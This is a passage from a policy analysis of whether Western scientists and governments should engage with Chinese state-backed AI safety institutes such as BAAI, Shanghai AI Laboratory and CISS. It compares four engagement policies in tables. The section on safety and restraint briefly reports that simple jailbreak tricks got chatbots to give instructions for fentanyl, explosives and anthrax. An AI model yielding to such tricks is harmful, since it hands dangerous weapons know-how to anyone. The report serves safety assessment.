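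Westinghouse had reactor designs worth stealing, but a discussion of how to report AI accidents contains very little worth stealing, so the case supports guarding technology more than it supports refusing to talk. The North Korean example is more relevant because it concerns promises that China made and did not keep, but Sheehan's approach does not rely on promises. He also agrees with de la Bruyère and Picarsic that a trade would be dangerous, and says the United States should walk away if Chinese officials only want to exchange safety measures for chips.

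Their prediction about that trade has not come true so far. Chinese officials asked for relief from export controls at the Geneva talks in 2024. But the new American limits on AI chips in November 2026 did not stop the two presidents from agreeing on "minimum guardrails" for AI in Shenzhen, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). If a later American government loosened the controls in return for safety pledges, the prediction would be much more plausible.

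### Who is persuaded, and of what

The word "legitimacy" is too vague to test until someone specifies whose opinion changes and what that person then does.

BAAI is the clearest example of an institute that used foreign contact to defend itself. When the Commerce Department listed it, BAAI's reply mentioned its part in international dialogues on AI safety. This did not persuade the American government, which has kept BAAI on the list, but such contact may have reassured scientists more. A young researcher who sees Yoshua Bengio on stage at BAAI's conference could easily assume that somebody has vetted the institute, and agree to a visit or a joint paper. A rise in such visits and papers after each famous guest would support the legitimation argument, but nobody has checked whether there is one.

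The Chinese government wants to convince a much larger audience, foreign governments and customers, that Chinese AI is safe and well regulated, so that they buy the models and adopt the standards. Alex Colville of China Media Project notes that China's 2017 national AI plan named international standing as the main benefit of AI, ahead of security and growth. His best evidence is an expert commentary published with the Cyberspace Administration of China's new AI safety framework. The commentary says the framework will "gain international trust in safety and compliance" and so help Chinese AI expand abroad.

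Some foreigners already believe much of this. In late 2025 *Nature* published an opinion article arguing that China leads the world in AI governance and that other governments should join the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed and has since launched in Shanghai. Colville considers this naive. But by his account the article relied on China's regulations, which would exist even if no foreigner had ever worked with BAAI. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes another means of persuasion, Beijing's offer of open-source AI to the rest of the world. Ministries in poorer countries that adopt a free Chinese model probably care more about the price than about who signed a statement in Venice.

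The reasons governments give for joining the new organisation could settle some of this. If officials mentioned the institutes' Western partners, engagement would have helped China's claim to leadership, but if they mentioned only free models, training and development money, its effect would be small.

Engagement also impresses people inside China, which complicates the case against it. If foreign recognition raises an institute's standing in Beijing, it presumably also helps the safety advocates who work there. The benefit that supporters claim and the harm that opponents fear therefore come largely from the same source. A foreign partner has some control over who gets the credit. Inviting a scientist because of a specific piece of work favours that scientist, whereas a signing ceremony favours everyone at the institute, including anyone who works for the PLA.

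### Talk about safety and restraint

Colville also argues that China's reputation for safety is better than its practice. China Media Project took about five minutes to get accurate instructions for making fentanyl, explosives and anthrax from DeepSeek's and Alibaba's chatbots, using a simple trick that had worked on ChatGPT three years earlier. Some of the models that Britain's institute tested took up to seven hours to break, though the institute did not name them. These results are worrying, but they concern companies, not the state-backed institutes. They could also support engagement, since developers with weak safeguards have the most to learn.

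A country shows restraint when it accepts slower progress for the sake of safety, which takes more than good safeguards. Chinese experts and the Chinese government have taken different positions on this. In Washington in April 2026, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi called for global efforts to regulate AI and even slow its development. That September, several American AI leaders renewed their own calls for a slowdown, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a coordinated approach. China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering" (SCSP, 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). Trump also opposed it, saying he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same way.

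Anyone who took Xue and Zeng for spokesmen of their government would have badly misjudged what it wanted, which is a real risk of dealing with well-connected advisers. But Beijing stated its position openly, so it did little to feign restraint. The two men were also evidently free to say something in Washington that their government did not support, which counts in favour of their candour.

This part of the case against engagement depends on someone in the West having relaxed because of what Chinese institutes said. No Western government is known to have loosened a control or cut a defence budget for that reason, and one clear case would greatly strengthen the argument. The argument would be weaker if a Chinese company delayed a profitable model because Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests had shown it to be dangerous, since that would be actual restraint.

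### The signal the listings send

A listing is partly a warning to universities and companies that cannot gather intelligence themselves. If American officials or famous scientists then meet the listed body, others may conclude that the warning is not serious. The events of 2026 mostly count against this argument, though it is plausible. The Pentagon ordered its university audits between the two presidents' agreements on AI in May and September, and all 30 universities complied, evidently because their lawyers paid more attention to the universities' funding than to the summits.

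Engagement could still weaken the listings by discouraging governments from making new ones. Xiao asks both countries to avoid imposing further sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue. The request is reasonable for someone who wants the talks to succeed, but with three summits in one year, almost every week falls shortly before a meeting, so a government that agreed might hardly ever list anyone. Commerce's pause in new listings seems to have served the trade truce and began long before the two presidents agreed to discuss AI, so it is not an example of engagement discouraging listings.

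An internal document showing that a listing was postponed because of an AI meeting would confirm the fear that AI talks hold back listings. If the trade truce ends and the AI dialogue continues, new listings by Commerce would suggest that the talks had not been holding them back.

A listing that gave reasons would be harder to undermine. A scientist who knows that BAAI is on a list, but not what it did, has little to weigh against seeing respected colleagues at its conference. Commerce could make the listing more persuasive by publishing more of its evidence, without anyone having to cancel a meeting.

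### Partners linked to surveillance

The human-rights objection is that scientists should not lend their skills or reputations to bodies that help the police persecute people, as the Human Rights Foundation alleges Zhejiang Lab and SAIRI do. This objection does not depend on whether engagement makes AI safer, or on whether the police in Xinjiang would have managed without Western help.

The foundation also criticises Western AI ethics centres for their silence on Chinese abuses of AI. Its researchers reviewed about 30 centres and found that only two had publicly condemned such abuses between 2020 and 2025. The silent ones include centres at Oxford, Cambridge and MIT, and the foundation stresses that their universities were working with Chinese institutions at the time. The finding would be stronger evidence if the foundation had also counted how often the centres condemn anyone. Their silence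 about China would look much worse if they regularly condemned abuses elsewhere, but many of them publish research and seldom denounce any government, so it may not be unusual.

The objection applies to some kinds of contact more than others. A joint paper on tracking people through a crowd could directly help the police, whereas a discussion of how to stop models from helping terrorists could not, although it might still improve the institute's reputation. The foundation itself asks only that universities check partners' human-rights records, disclose all their foreign partnerships, and give ethics centres wider mandates. Universities could do all of this and still work with Chinese institutes that passed the check.

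Procurement notices, patents and police publications can sometimes show whether an institute's research reaches the police. The objection would be strong against Shanghai AI Laboratory if such records showed police using methods it had developed with foreigners. The laboratory's joint work with SenseTime is a reason to check them.

### Four policies

A government or university can choose among four broad policies. It can refuse all contact with the institutes, talk to them but do nothing else, vary the depth of its engagement by institute and topic, or leave everything to official talks between governments. The table compares these policies on five criteria.

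| Policy | Effect on safety in China | What foreigners learn | Risk of leaks | Prestige for the institutes | Survives a political quarrel? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contact | Only through published work | What China publishes | Lowest | Lowest | Nothing to lose |
| Dialogue only | Some, through ideas and advocates | Priorities, fears and who has influence | Low | Moderate | Fairly well |
| Engagement sorted by institute and topic | Potentially the greatest | Also how good the tests are | Depends on the sorting | Moderate to high | In part |
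| Official channels alone | Depends on who attends | Mainly government positions | Low | Low | Badly |

Few people defend refusing all contact permanently. De la Bruyère and Picarsic come closest, but they allow for future cooperation, which they say "should be earned, not assumed". Refusing contact makes it harder to tell when a partner has earned cooperation. It also does not stop Chinese institutes from reading Western research, so it prevents less leakage than it might seem to.

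R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* favours talking, as long as the United States accepts no enforceable limits on its AI companies. R Street, a free-market think tank in Washington, points out that the Washington Naval Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention also began with talk. Its worry is about treaties, however, and state-backed institutes cannot sign them, so a dialogue between scientists carries little of that danger. But participants in such a dialogue can describe their tests for years without anyone finding out whether the tests work.

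Sorting by institute and topic would allow some joint testing. RAND considers nontechnical subjects, such as risk management and incident reporting, safer and thinks the United States could learn from China's experience with compulsory incident reports. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (Knight and Singer, 2026) suggests that the two countries share how they look for dangers but not what they find. Sheehan goes a little further and would want even an adversary to adopt a technique that made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable. Those numbers are only illustrative, and nobody can measure such a ratio in advance. RAND also warns that a lead of even a few months could matter if AI progress speeds up, in which case a 2 per cent gain in capability might not be minor. Sorting this way also requires people who can judge both the technology and the partner, and most universities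 have few of them.

Official channels have authority that scientists lack. Sullivan writes that there is "no substitute" for direct talks between governments, though he does not propose ending unofficial ones. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a permanent forum with regular meetings and a narrow scope. Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. It is a good model, but it also shows that political disputes can interrupt such talks. China cancelled the meetings in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan and did not resume them until 2024.

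Governments would also struggle without outside help. Kimmel notes that both governments are still recruiting experts and working out their positions, and advises them to bring in people who know AI safety. According to EconoTimes, the public statements about the new incident channel do not explain what would happen after an alert.

### Applying the policies to three institutes

| Policy | BAAI | Shanghai AI Laboratory | CISS |
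|---|---|---|---|
| No contact | Westerners stop attending its conference and dialogues | Foreigners can only read its reports | The dialogue with Brookings ends |
| Dialogue only | Lawful, but BAAI can cite it in its own defence | Talk about test methods, but no joint tests | No change |
| Sorted by institute and topic | Talk, and work that both sides will publish | Joint tests of public models, nothing on tracking people | No change |
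| Official channels alone | Takes part only if both governments agree | Could supply technical experts | The dialogue with Brookings ends, but CISS can still brief Chinese officials |

The choice between dialogue and sorted engagement matters much less for CISS and BAAI than the general debate suggests. CISS has no models or laboratory, so it can offer only dialogue. BAAI has models and tests, but the Entity List makes it very hard for Americans to give it anything unpublished. A careful American group that sorted its projects would therefore talk to BAAI and publish openly, which is only slightly more than dialogue. European or Singaporean groups have more freedom.

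The two policies differ most for Shanghai AI Laboratory, because it has tests worth checking and no known listing prevents engagement. Under a dialogue-only policy, foreigners would hear about its tests but could not check them. Under sorted engagement, they could run the same tests on the same public models and compare the results. They would also risk lending legitimacy to a laboratory that competes to build advanced AI and has worked with SenseTime. A partner could reduce that risk by publishing the terms and the results, including unflattering ones, and by excluding any work on identifying or tracking people.

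Foreigners benefit most from BAAI through its conferences and joint statements, which also bring BAAI the most publicity. Scientists who want the meetings without the publicity could hold them in a third country under another host's name and invite BAAI's researchers as individuals.

CISS already works in a similar way. It and the Brookings Institution have held their dialogue in neutral countries, with funding from the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. Limiting engagement to official channels would end this dialogue, which continued through the long gap in official talks after May 2024.
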